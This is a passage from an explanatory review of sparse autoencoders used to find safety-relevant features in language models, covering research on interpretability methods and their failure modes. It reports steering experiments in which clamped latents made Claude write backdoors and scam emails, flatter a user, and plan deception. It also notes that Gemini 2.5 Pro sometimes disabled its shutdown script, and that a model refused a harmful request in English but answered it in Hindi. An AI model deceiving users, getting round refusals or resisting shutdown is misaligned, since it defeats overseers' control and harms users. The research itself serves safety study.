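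A threshold does not remove all the cross-talk. Medical text of strength 1.5 gives 0.528 on the harmful latent, so the false alarm from the first version of the example returns at full strength. A TopK SAE uses no threshold and keeps only the k largest numbers for each token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, argued that this is too rigid, because some tokens carry more information than others. Three invented texts show the difference:

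| Text | Harmful | Chemistry | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense medical text, strength 1.5 | 0.528 | −1.404 | 1.5 |
| Harmful request (1) inside chemistry homework (2) | 1 | 2 | −1.52 |
| Text with none of the three features | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With k = 1, TopK keeps the 1.5 in the first row, which removes the false alarm. In the second row it keeps the 2 and drops the value for the harmful request. BatchTopK keeps an average of k values per text across the whole batch, so for three texts it keeps the three largest numbers in the table, 2, 1.5 and 1. This keeps the value for the harmful request, still removes the false alarm, and keeps nothing for the empty text. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so that the reading for one text doesn't depend on which others the SAE processes with it.

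On GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK rebuilt activations more accurately than TopK with the same average number of active latents. BatchTopK used as few as one latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others. It also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU on both models, but when Bussmann and colleagues put the rebuilt activations back into Gemma, BatchTopK damaged the model's predictions less than JumpReLU only at the sparsest of three settings.

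They did not measure whether the latents were interpretable. This matters because better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably make an SAE more useful for later tasks, as Barez and colleagues point out.

### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE breaks down the activations at one place in the model, but it doesn't show how the model computed them. A transcoder uses a layer of sparse latents to predict an MLP block's output from its input, so its latents describe what the block does. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can contribute to the outputs of its own layer's MLP block and all later ones. This makes it easier to trace how one latent affects another, but the approximation can be rough. When researchers replaced the outputs of every MLP block in an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder's predictions, the model's top prediction for the next token stayed the same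 on only about half the prompts. A crosscoder uses one shared set of latents to rebuild the activations of several layers, so a feature that persists through many layers appears as one latent. It can also rebuild the activations of two models, so researchers can use it for model diffing, the search for what training changed inside a model.

### Safety latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Early SAE experiments used small models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs with an L1 penalty on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In a sample of 10 million tokens,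 about 2% of the latents in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest never became active, which leaves roughly 12 million working latents in the largest.

Some latents responded to topics that matter for safety. To test whether they also affected the model's behaviour, the researchers clamped them, which means holding a latent at a fixed value whatever the input. They usually chose a multiple of the highest value they had observed.

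One latent responded to security vulnerabilities in code. Clamping it to five times its maximum made Claude write a short C program that reserved one byte too few for a string and never released the memory. Without the intervention, Claude wrote the program correctly. A second latent responded to discussions of backdoors and to pictures of hidden cameras, although the SAE was trained only on text. Clamping it made Claude write a working backdoor that opened a network port and included a variable named "socket_backdoor".

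The sycophancy latents included one for extravagant praise. When a user said they had just invented the phrase "stop and smell the roses", Claude normally replied that the saying was old. With the praise latent set to five times its maximum activation, Claude called the user an unmatched genius.

The researchers also found latents for manipulation, treacherous turns, biding one's time and secrecy. Clamping the secrecy latent made Claude plan, while thinking out loud in a scratchpad, to lie to the user and keep a secret. Clamping other latents reduced dishonesty. When a user asks Claude to forget a word, Claude normally claims to have done so, although a transformer can't forget a word within a conversation. The researchers noticed that a latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before that reply. Clamping it to twice its maximum made Claude reveal the word and explain that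 it could not forget it. Clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

The latents for dangerous content included ones for biological weapons and scam emails. Claude normally refused to write an email asking someone for money, but with the scam latent set to ten times its maximum, it wrote one requesting a million dollars. A more general latent, for texts about drugs, theft, slurs and violence, helps explain Claude's refusals. When a user asked how to make methamphetamine, this latent had the largest estimated contribution to the word "cannot" in Claude's answer.

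Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of these latents. A model trained on many stories about betrayal, flattery and killer robots will represent those things, but representing lying does not mean that it can lie, or that it does. They think it is more interesting to ask when the latents become active. They add that their work does not show that any of the latents are useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be. The clamping results are also limited, because most of them used values several times higher than any the researchers had observed. They show what the direction can make the model do, but not what the latent does at ordinary strengths.

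The paper also compares the latents with differences of means. For a few concepts, the researchers computed a difference of means from the same handful of examples they had used to find the latent. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that scored highest on them, and most of the directions failed to steer the model even where the latent succeeded. This comparison favours the SAE, since a difference of means from so few examples is noisy. But it does show that once someone has trained the SAE, a few prompts can be enough to find a usable direction in it.

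### Why safety concepts are hard to find

These SAEs are trained without labels, so the training text determines which concepts get a latent. The loss is an average over all the text, so a rare concept contributes little to it. Suppose harmful requests of strength 1 appear in one text out of 10,000. Leaving them out of the dictionary adds at most 0.0001 to the average reconstruction error. Using a latent instead to reduce the error by 0.01 on one text in ten lowers the average error by 0.001, ten times as much. A dictionary of limited size will therefore tend to represent common subjects in fine detail before it covers rare ones at all.

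Templeton and colleagues found in practice that they needed larger dictionaries to get latents for rarer concepts. They think even their largest dictionary probably missed most of the features in the one layer they studied, and that finding all the features in every layer with their method would take more computing power than training Claude did. The text they trained the dictionaries on also contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with its users, where a developer would most want to find features for refusal or sycophancy.

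One way to make an unsupervised method give more weight to safety is to add some supervision. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this for the open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, covering pornography, politics, violence and terror. They trained the SAEs on questions and answers about these subjects, so the concepts were no longer rare in the training data. They then addressed two practical problems: how to choose among several SAEs and how to explain thousands of latents at a tolerable cost.

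Explaining every latent of every SAE before choosing an SAE would take far too much compute, so the researchers had a language model rewrite each of 10,000 queries to remove the sensitive concept and change as little else as possible. In one pair, a report that police shot a man dead after a knife attack became a report that police injured a man after a fight. They scored each SAE mainly by how many of its latents were active on the original but not on the rewritten version in more than a quarter of the pairs.

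They tested the score on six SAEs from layer 17, five trained on the output of the MLP block and one on the residual stream. Each had ten times as many latents as the model has dimensions at that point. k is the number of latents that TopK keeps for each token.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Latents that separate the pairs | Safety latents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output, k = 20 | 0.0346 | 130 | 366 |
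| MLP output, k = 200 | 0.0191 | 406 | 1,160 |
| MLP output, k = 500 | 0.0125 | 215 | 775 |
| MLP output, k = 1,000 | 0.0061 | 25 | 264 |
| MLP output, k = 2,000 | 0.0004 | 3 | 0 |
| Residual stream, k = 200 | 0.0858 | 120 | 505 |

The SAE with the best reconstruction had no safety latents, so choosing by reconstruction error, the usual measure, would have meant picking the worst of the six for finding safety features. Weng and colleagues suggest that as an SAE becomes less sparse, more of its latents represent common concepts, leaving fewer for the small part of the activation space that safety occupies.

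Their score correctly identified the SAE with the most safety latents and got most of the order right, though it ranked the residual-stream SAE below the one with k = 20, which had fewer safety latents. Some agreement is to be expected, because the researchers also used pairs of this kind to decide which latents counted as safety latents. The SAE with the most safety latents did not have the clearest ones. The explanations for its latents predicted their activity less well, on average, than those for any other SAE that had safety latents.

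The second problem was that checking explanations takes a lot of computation. A standard method gives a language model the explanation of a latent, asks it to predict the latent's activation on every token of a text, and scores the explanation by how closely the predictions match the real activations. *Safe-SAIL* splits each text into eight segments and asks the model only whether the latent is active in each. This reduced the text the model had to generate by about 55%, and the scores correlated at 0.8 with those from the token-by-token method.

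The resulting public collection contains 1,758 safety latents with explanations. Many of the explanations match their latents only loosely. For the best of the three models used to write them, the average correlation between predicted and real activations was about 0.33.

The researchers used the collection to investigate why the model refused an English request about selling a child for sex but answered the same request in Hindi. Several latents for sexual exploitation and human trafficking were active on the English version. On the Hindi version, the activation of one fell from 0.62 to zero and that of another from 0.47 to 0.18. These drops are consistent with the model failing to recognise the concept in Hindi, but they are only a correlation in one case.

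They also ran small steering tests. Amplifying one latent for profanity raised the share of unsafe replies to abusive queries in English from 0% to 84%, and to 98% at a higher strength. Amplifying a latent for pornography raised unsafe replies from 22% to 74%, but the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from about 50% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Because the model lost so much of its knowledge, the second result is weaker evidence about what the latent does.

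People write about all four subjects, and a language model can delete them from a query. Deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, is harder to turn into pairs, and Weng and colleagues leave it for future work.

### One set of latents for each turn

Even a dictionary that contains the right latent may be hard to use. An SAE with 128 active latents per token produces 128,000 activation values for a 1,000-token reply, and many of those latents track punctuation, grammar or a particular word. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) say in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that standard SAEs often recover only concepts that are noisy or tied to individual tokens. Bhalla and colleagues address this by training some latents to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens, according to a summary by later researchers.

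In a project for the Anthropic Fellows Program, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) used a simpler method. They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in a conversation turn (a single message from the user or the assistant) and trained an SAE to reconstruct that average. Each turn then has one set of active latents, however long it is. Averaging tends to cancel what varies from token to token and preserve what persists, such as the topic or the tone. Persona vectors use the same kind of average, but they need a pair of instructions for each trait, while the SAE's directions are learned without any.

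They trained a turn-averaged BatchTopK SAE with 32,768 latents, an average of 128 of them active, and an ordinary per-token SAE of the same size for comparison. Both used the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on assistant replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. In one test conversation, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain the digit 9, and the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. The strongest per-token latents were about digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE had a latent for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle.

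The broader comparison used 2,000 turns that neither SAE was trained on. To measure discrimination, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a turn's active latents and asked it to pick that turn out of ten. It succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with per-token latents, which often reveal specific words. To measure coverage, they asked a judge which of two lists of latents more completely described the turn's general characteristics, such as its topic, tone and purpose. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which summarises the work, reports that the judge preferred the turn-averaged list 77% of the time. The full paper reports about 80% against per-token latents ranked by their highest activation in the turn.

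The coverage result depends on how the researchers ran the judge. When they wrote the beginning of the judge's answer for it, a common way to get output in a fixed format, its preference for the turn-averaged latents fell to 51%, no better than chance. A second judge preferred these latents 68% of the time without this technique and 84% with it. Der and colleagues also compared the latents' descriptions with a written summary of the turn, using a similarity score instead of a judge. The turn-averaged latents again came first, but narrowly, at 0.663 against 0.647 for the better of two per-token rankings. Language models wrote both the descriptions and the summaries, so this measure also depends on them. Anthropic asks readers to treat the findings like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

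Averaging also weakens the signal from any behaviour that takes up only a small part of a reply. If 10 tokens in a turn of 200 have a harmful feature at strength 1 and the rest lack it, the average is 0.05, which would fall below a threshold like the one in the two-neuron example. Der and colleagues therefore also tested a nested SAE, in which half the latents learn to rebuild the average while the full set learns to rebuild each token. Its reconstruction was only slightly worse than that of the two specialised SAEs. Its latents had lower coverage than the per-token ones when scored by the judge, but slightly higher coverage on the measure without a judge, at 0.658 against 0.647.

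The method could help an investigator trace a model's behaviour back through a longer conversation. In one 14-turn example, the assistant first refused, then complied, and finally produced repetitive nonsense. The researchers started from the nonsense and worked backwards through the latents with the largest estimated contributions. With turn-averaged SAEs, they found a latent for attempts to override safety rules, and then latents for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. With per-token SAEs, they found latents for names of chemical compounds and for JSON, a data format. They did this tracing by hand, for a single conversation.

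They also checked which latents became more active when instructions told the model to be evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. For evil, both kinds of SAE gave sensible results. The turn-averaged latents included one for insulting people and one for playing evil characters, and several per-token latents were for "jailbroken" characters that give dangerous instructions. For sycophancy, the top turn-averaged latent was for friendly farewells, followed by one for praise in the workplace. For hallucination, the turn-averaged latent that rose most, to 45 times its level under the opposite instruction, was described as "Assistant declining to make predictions about uncertain future events". This is strange, because a model that is inventing facts should decline less often. The latent may respond to questions about the future however the model answers them, in which case its description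 is wrong.

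## Where sparse autoencoders miss or distort a safety feature

The description of the latent for declining to make predictions may be wrong. But even an accurately described latent can be a poor detector, because it may stay inactive on some texts that contain its concept. Researchers have traced several such faults to the way SAEs learn. Linear probes have detected concepts better than SAEs in most direct tests.

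### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, described a fault that arises when one feature never occurs without another, more general one. The two-neuron example can show how it works. The harmful direction is still (0.8, 0.6), but let (0.6, −0.8), which stood for chemistry homework, now stand for poison recipes. Homework can appear without any harm, whereas every request for a poison recipe is harmful. Such a request therefore contains both features, and at strength 1 each they produce the activations (1.4, −0.2). Two dictionaries can rebuild this exactly:

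| | One latent per feature | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Direction of latent 2 | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.99, −0.14) |
| Other harmful request | Latent 1 at 1 | Latent 1 at 1 |
| Request for a poison recipe | Both latents at 1 | Latent 2 at 1.41 |
| Sparsity penalty for the poison request | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The second dictionary has the lower loss, so training favours it, but its latent 2 has absorbed the harmful direction. With encoder weights of (0.2, 1.4), latent 1 has an activation of 1 for an ordinary harmful request and 0 for a request for a poison recipe. A detector that relies on latent 1 will miss every poison request, although projecting the same activations onto (0.8, 0.6) gives 1. Reading the texts that activate latent 1 won't reveal the problem, because they are all harmful requests.

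Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with artificial data. They placed four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature. When they made a specific feature appear only alongside a general one, the general feature's latent stopped responding whenever the specific feature was present, and the direction of the specific feature's latent became a mixture of the two. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation.

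To look for feature absorption in a real model, researchers chose a concept whose correct label is never in doubt, the first letter of a word. They used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. One latent looked like a detector for words starting with S, but on "short" it was inactive and a latent for that specific word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to a linear probe for S as the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S signal. Removing its contribution had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. When the researchers took the S component out of the latent's direction beforehand, removing the latent had little effect.

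To measure how common this was, they looked for words that a linear probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents for the letter were inactive. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other latent had a much larger effect on the model's answer than the rest and pointed partly along the probe's direction.

absorption rate = number of absorbed words / number of words the probe correctly identifies

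This probably underestimates absorption, since it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed signal or the main latent is only weakly active. Even so, absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including ones for small Qwen and Llama models, and the probe classified words better than any SAE's letter latents did.

These spelling experiments don't show how often a latent for harmful requests misses a kind of harm, but harm has the same structure as spelling, with a general concept and many specific cases that never occur without it. Absorption was also more common in larger and sparser SAEs, which is a problem because Templeton and colleagues needed larger dictionaries to find rare concepts at all. Matryoshka SAEs partly address this. They contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, and the small ones have to reconstruct the activations without help from the more specific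 latents. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that this modest change seemed to have reduced absorption substantially.

### Splitting

A larger dictionary may also replace one general latent with several narrower ones. For example, a latent for harmful requests might split into latents for weapons, fraud and self-harm. In one of the Gemma SAEs, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lower-case l. To detect such splits, they trained a probe on the best k latents and then on the best k + 1, and counted the extra latent as part of a split if it raised the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03.

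Splitting does less damage than absorption, because a researcher can usually recognise the pieces and combine them. A detector that uses only one piece will still miss the cases that the others respond to. Barez and colleagues note that the pieces can also be less useful than the original. A latent that responds to "bank" in both senses might split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, but it might instead be replaced by latents that respond to the word in any context.

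### Different seeds, different latents

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. They found the same instability in several layers of three language models. The newer TopK SAEs remove shrinkage, but they were less stable than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

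*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated for each latent the probability that a similar one would appear in an independently trained SAE. Stable latents, those likely to recur, carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable latents had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare words or other surface patterns.

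In experiments with artificial data, SAEs trained with different seeds found the same low-dimensional region of the activation space but divided it into latents differently, so the unstable latents were not just noise. In the two-neuron plane, for example, if the activations are spread evenly, a pair of latents at right angles works just as well after a 45-degree rotation, and the random seed determines which pair the SAE learns.

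Variation between training seeds is a particular concern for safety features, which are often rare. Barez and colleagues write that frequent, semantically clear features tend to be stable, while rare or context-specific ones vary a lot. If an investigator finds no latent for a suspected behaviour, another seed might have produced one. Training several SAEs and comparing them would help, but would take several times as much compute.

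### Readable latents in untrained models

A latent that responds to a recognisable set of texts may not represent a concept the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by applying SAEs to a control group of transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Automated scores for how well descriptions fit the latents did not distinguish these models from trained ones.

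Part of the explanation may be that text has structure of its own. Even a transformer with random weights gives each token its own vector, so an SAE can find directions that correspond to particular words. A latent for the word "bomb" could therefore receive a good score even if the model has no concept of danger. A readable description alone is weak evidence for such concepts, although the result doesn't show that trained models lack them.

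### The identifiability problem

Instability across seeds points to a more general difficulty. Suppose a model really does build its activations from a fixed set of features:

activation = sum of (feature strength × feature direction) + noise

The features are identifiable if training an SAE reliably recovers these directions and strengths, apart from the order and scale of the latents. Classical results guarantee this only when the directions are close enough to perpendicular. When they overlap more, different sparse combinations can produce the same activation. In the two-neuron example, medical text with chemistry produced the same activation as a faint harmful request. Barez and colleagues think large overlaps are probably unavoidable in language models. They recommend treating an SAE's latents as one workable approximation among several, since there may be no unique set of true features.

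A different approach is to change the model to make the problem easier. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2025 in which researchers kept an SAE fixed and fine-tuned the language model so that its activations became sparse combinations of the SAE's directions. The model largely kept its performance. In 2026 Miller and colleagues trained the model and the SAE together and pushed the SAE's directions towards right angles, which makes each activation's decomposition unique and easier to recover. But the results apply to the modified model. If a developer wants to know whether an existing model has learned to deceive, the fine-tuning might alter the features they need to examine. Exact right angles would also limit the SAE to as many latents as the space has dimensions.

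### Tests on harmful intent

An SAE can also lose a signal altogether, because it never reconstructs activations perfectly and no latent captures the information left in the reconstruction error. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured this loss on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, in the best-known comparison between SAEs and linear probes.

The task was to recognise prompts in which the user wanted something harmful. The researchers expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar data, because a probe limited to a few interpretable latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. They took harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, both public datasets. They added jailbreaks, phrasings designed to get past a model's safety training, to some of the harmful requests. They also put alarming text inside harmless tasks, such as counting the words in it, so that a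 probe could not succeed just by recognising dangerous vocabulary.

They trained on 4,046 prompts and kept 3,850 for a test outside the training distribution. The test prompts came from other datasets and used different jailbreaks and different innocent tasks, such as repeating a text in capital letters. A linear probe on the residual stream at layer 20 had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the test prompts.

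The best single latent could not separate the training examples. Probes that combined about 20 latents separated them and handled new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. One possible reason was that the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had not been trained on the model's own replies in conversations. Fine-tuning them on such conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

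The researchers also trained linear probes on the reconstructions, which shows how much the SAEs had lost before anyone selected latents. Using reconstructions lowered the probes' score by only 0.0018 on the familiar test data, but by 0.048 on the unfamiliar prompts, or 0.039 with the fine-tuned SAE. A developer who tested only on familiar data would have concluded that the SAE preserved nearly everything.

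Smith and colleagues could not tell which of several explanations was right, but suspected a mixture. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would need many latents to represent it. The SAE may have failed to learn the relevant concepts cleanly. It may also have latents for accidental patterns, in which case using only a few latents does not protect against those patterns.

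The comparison leaves out one contribution from the SAEs, which is that they helped expose a flaw in an early version of the data. A latent for question marks separated the two groups because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before the final test. Without the SAEs, they might have missed the flaw, and the linear probe would probably have learned to use the question marks.

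### Tests on 113 datasets

Because a single task could be unusually hard for SAEs, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 classification datasets, on subjects from grammar to whether a named athlete plays basketball. They ran their main tests on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the central ones on Llama-3.1-8B. For each dataset, they selected the latents (usually 16 or 128) whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them.

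Researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had good alternatives. For each dataset, they chose whichever of five ordinary methods did best on validation data and recorded its test score. Then they added SAE probes to the options and chose again. With plenty of training data, they selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes did not improve the average score with few training examples or unbalanced classes either. With mislabelled examples, validation data would be misleading, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

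They also changed the test data in eight tasks, for example by translating it, and SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a latent for living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The latents for exploitation that Weng and colleagues studied weakened similarly between English and Hindi. A safety monitor built on such latents could miss a harmful request because the user wrote it in another language.

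Anthropic researchers had earlier found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting misuse related to biology. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that this advantage came from the choice of baseline. The Anthropic researchers had used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, while Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE probes had used only the last token in their own main experiments. On 60 of the datasets, taking the highest activation raised the share on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But when the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to use, the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say that results favouring SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they had worked harder on the alternative.

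One exception was a latent for ungrammatical text. It often disagreed with the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the labels were often wrong. On mislabelled sentences, the latent did better than logistic regression when the researchers took the majority verdict of three language models as the correct answer. This is likely because the SAE learned the latent without seeing the faulty labels. The result could matter for safety, where people may disagree about whether a reply is deceptive or harmful.

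### Better reconstruction and better detection

It is unclear whether newer SAE designs would fix these problems. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs on Gemma-2-2B, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs. Newer ones did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. *SAEBench* (2025), which compares SAEs on a wider set of tasks, found that lower reconstruction error did not reliably lead to better scores. The SAE without safety latents in the study by Weng and colleagues was an extreme case.

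Part of the mismatch may come from the tests. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined six SAEBench measures. It repeated each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracked the scores during SAE training, and, where possible, checked the measures on artificial activations with 16,384 known features. Two measures failed badly. One removes the latents associated with a class, such as a profession, and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. The other removes latents for a misleading cue and checks whether a biased classifier becomes less biased. With 500 latents removed, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

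The measure based on the 113 probing datasets was the most reliable, with scores that varied by only about 0.2% between seeds. But it also had trouble distinguishing similar SAEs. In a comparison of four closely related designs, only seven of 34 measures distinguished them with confidence, and four of those seven were measures of reconstruction. So when an SAE with better reconstruction does no better on a benchmark, the benchmark may be too noisy to detect a small improvement.

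This audit doesn't weaken the case for linear probes, since the comparisons by Smith and Kantamneni did not use the two faulty measures. Some newer evidence favours SAEs for known concepts, but it concerns steering. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that steering with selected latents defended four models against jailbreaks better than steering with an ordinary mean difference.

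### Discovery instead of detection

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that the negative results all come from tasks in which researchers began with a concept, such as harmful intent, and tried to detect or change it. SAEs have done better at finding concepts that researchers had not specified in advance. For example, researchers used SAEs to find which properties of a reply predict that people will prefer it, without starting from a list of candidates. They found that human preference data often favoured toxic replies.

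An unreliable latent can also still be useful for discovery. If a latent suggests that people prefer toxic replies, a researcher can test the claim without the SAE by labelling replies for toxicity directly. Monitoring has no such second step, so any text the latent misses goes undetected.

The best support for using SAEs to generate hypotheses comes from studies that compared them with other methods. Peng and colleagues describe work on questions such as which concepts in a headline predict clicks. The SAE produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods such as asking a language model, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. The advantage can disappear on simpler problems. Kantamneni and colleagues used a punctuation latent to discover that, in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They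 could have learned the same from an ordinary probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and seeing that it responded most strongly to punctuation.

The faults described above also affect discovery, mainly by hiding concepts. Absorption can make a concept look narrower than it is, and an SAE trained with a different seed can leave it out. An SAE can therefore help show that a model represents something unexpected, but finding no suspicious latent is poor evidence that the model is safe.

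Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, made a different objection in an online exchange about the DeepMind results. He argued that even an SAE that decomposed the activations perfectly might not produce sparse probes that generalise better. The experiment tests whether classifiers work better when they depend on only a few concepts, and they may not, however good the SAE is. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that he would have accepted SAEs coming a close second, but that such a large gap suggested they had failed to find the right concepts. He added that this experiment was only one reason the team had changed its mind. Other applications had also failed, and most of the successes either seemed contrived or concerned discovery.

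Marks also sees a use for SAEs between detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones, when a researcher knows what to look for but has no data that isolates it. For example, a model could learn to state what it believes or what its human supervisor believes, and in most training data the two answers are the same. If an SAE had separate latents for the two behaviours, a researcher could tell them apart without labelled examples.

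Marks and his co-authors had used a sparse autoencoder on a simpler problem, removing the influence of gender from a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies. They read descriptions of the latents the classifier used and removed those related to gender. This worked without examples that separated gender from profession. Later work showed that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepts that this made the task easier than he had thought, and he is now less confident that the method will work on harder ones.

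### Pragmatic interpretability

After its negative results, the DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader change in the team's approach. The team had previously aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks as completely as possible. It now recommends starting from a safety goal, such as finding evidence that a model is scheming against its developers, and then choosing a proxy task, which measures progress towards that goal on today's models. It also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new methods only where those fail.

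One of the team's main reasons was its own experience with SAEs, which it had worked on for much of 2024. It had measured progress by reconstruction error and sparsity, but in hindsight could not say how much a given reduction in error mattered, or how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. The team learned more from the tests on harmful intent, because they could prove a prediction wrong. It still calls SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but thinks researchers who already know what they want to study should usually build a labelled dataset.

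*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Nanda's team also investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

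One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can predict the most important scientific advances from their applications, and that researchers who plan around near-term usefulness are less likely to make them. The essay concedes that this might be true and says that some of the field should keep doing basic research, but argues that too many researchers already prefer such work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that interpretability methods take a lot of resources, and that judging them against less demanding methods that never look inside the model favours whatever beats the baseline, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model.

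The DeepMind team argues that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In the team's main example, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and others who did not know the goal had to work it out.

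## Narrowing millions of features to one candidate

A team that uses an SAE to look for a model's hidden goal may have two million latents to search. Examining each one would take far too long, so researchers rank the latents with a score that is quick to compute and study only the highest-ranked ones. But with so many latents, some will seem related to any behaviour by chance.

Suppose the team writes ten pairs of texts, where only one text in each pair shows the behaviour, and keeps every latent that is more active on that text in all ten pairs. An unrelated latent that is equally likely to be more active on either text passes with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Out of 2 million such latents, about 2,000 will pass. If ten latents are connected to the behaviour and all of them pass, more than 99% of the shortlist is unrelated to it.

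Ten new pairs would remove all but about two of the 2,000 false latents, and the ten real ones would pass again. The old pairs can't remove any more, because every latent on the shortlist has already passed them.

Statistical methods can also limit the share of false finds. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used one to find latents in a small model, Pythia-70M, that help tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The method creates a synthetic copy of each latent that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the labels. It keeps a latent only if a classifier relies on it clearly more than on its copy. Of the 512 latents tested, 129 passed at a setting meant to keep false finds to 10% of the list, or about 13 latents. That guarantee assumes the activations are roughly bell-shaped, which is a poor fit for latents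 that are usually zero. The method also needs more texts than latents, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 most active of the SAE's 32,768 latents. In a search for a rare and dangerous behaviour, that could discard the latent that matters.

Checking a latent on new texts guards against a lucky match but not against label leaks, which recur in new texts from the same collection. This check also can't show that the latent affects the behaviour. Testing that means changing the latent, then generating and grading many responses, so researchers do this only for shortlisted latents.

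### Ranking by activation on paired texts

The simplest way to rank latents is by the difference in their average activation between texts with and without the behaviour. Kantamneni and colleagues chose latents for their probes this way, and Weng and colleagues similarly compared sensitive queries with harmless rewrites.

Such rankings can be a poor guide to what happens when someone changes a latent. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that a statistical ranking placed first hardly changed this probability, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, while altering the activations only a quarter as much. They picked the example afterwards to illustrate the point, but they also proved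 a general result. Testing a model on a set of prompts can reveal how its output varies along the directions in which the activations for those prompts differ, but not along others. Two models could therefore agree on every prompt and still react in opposite ways to an intervention that pushes the activations in some other direction.

### Comparing a model before and after training

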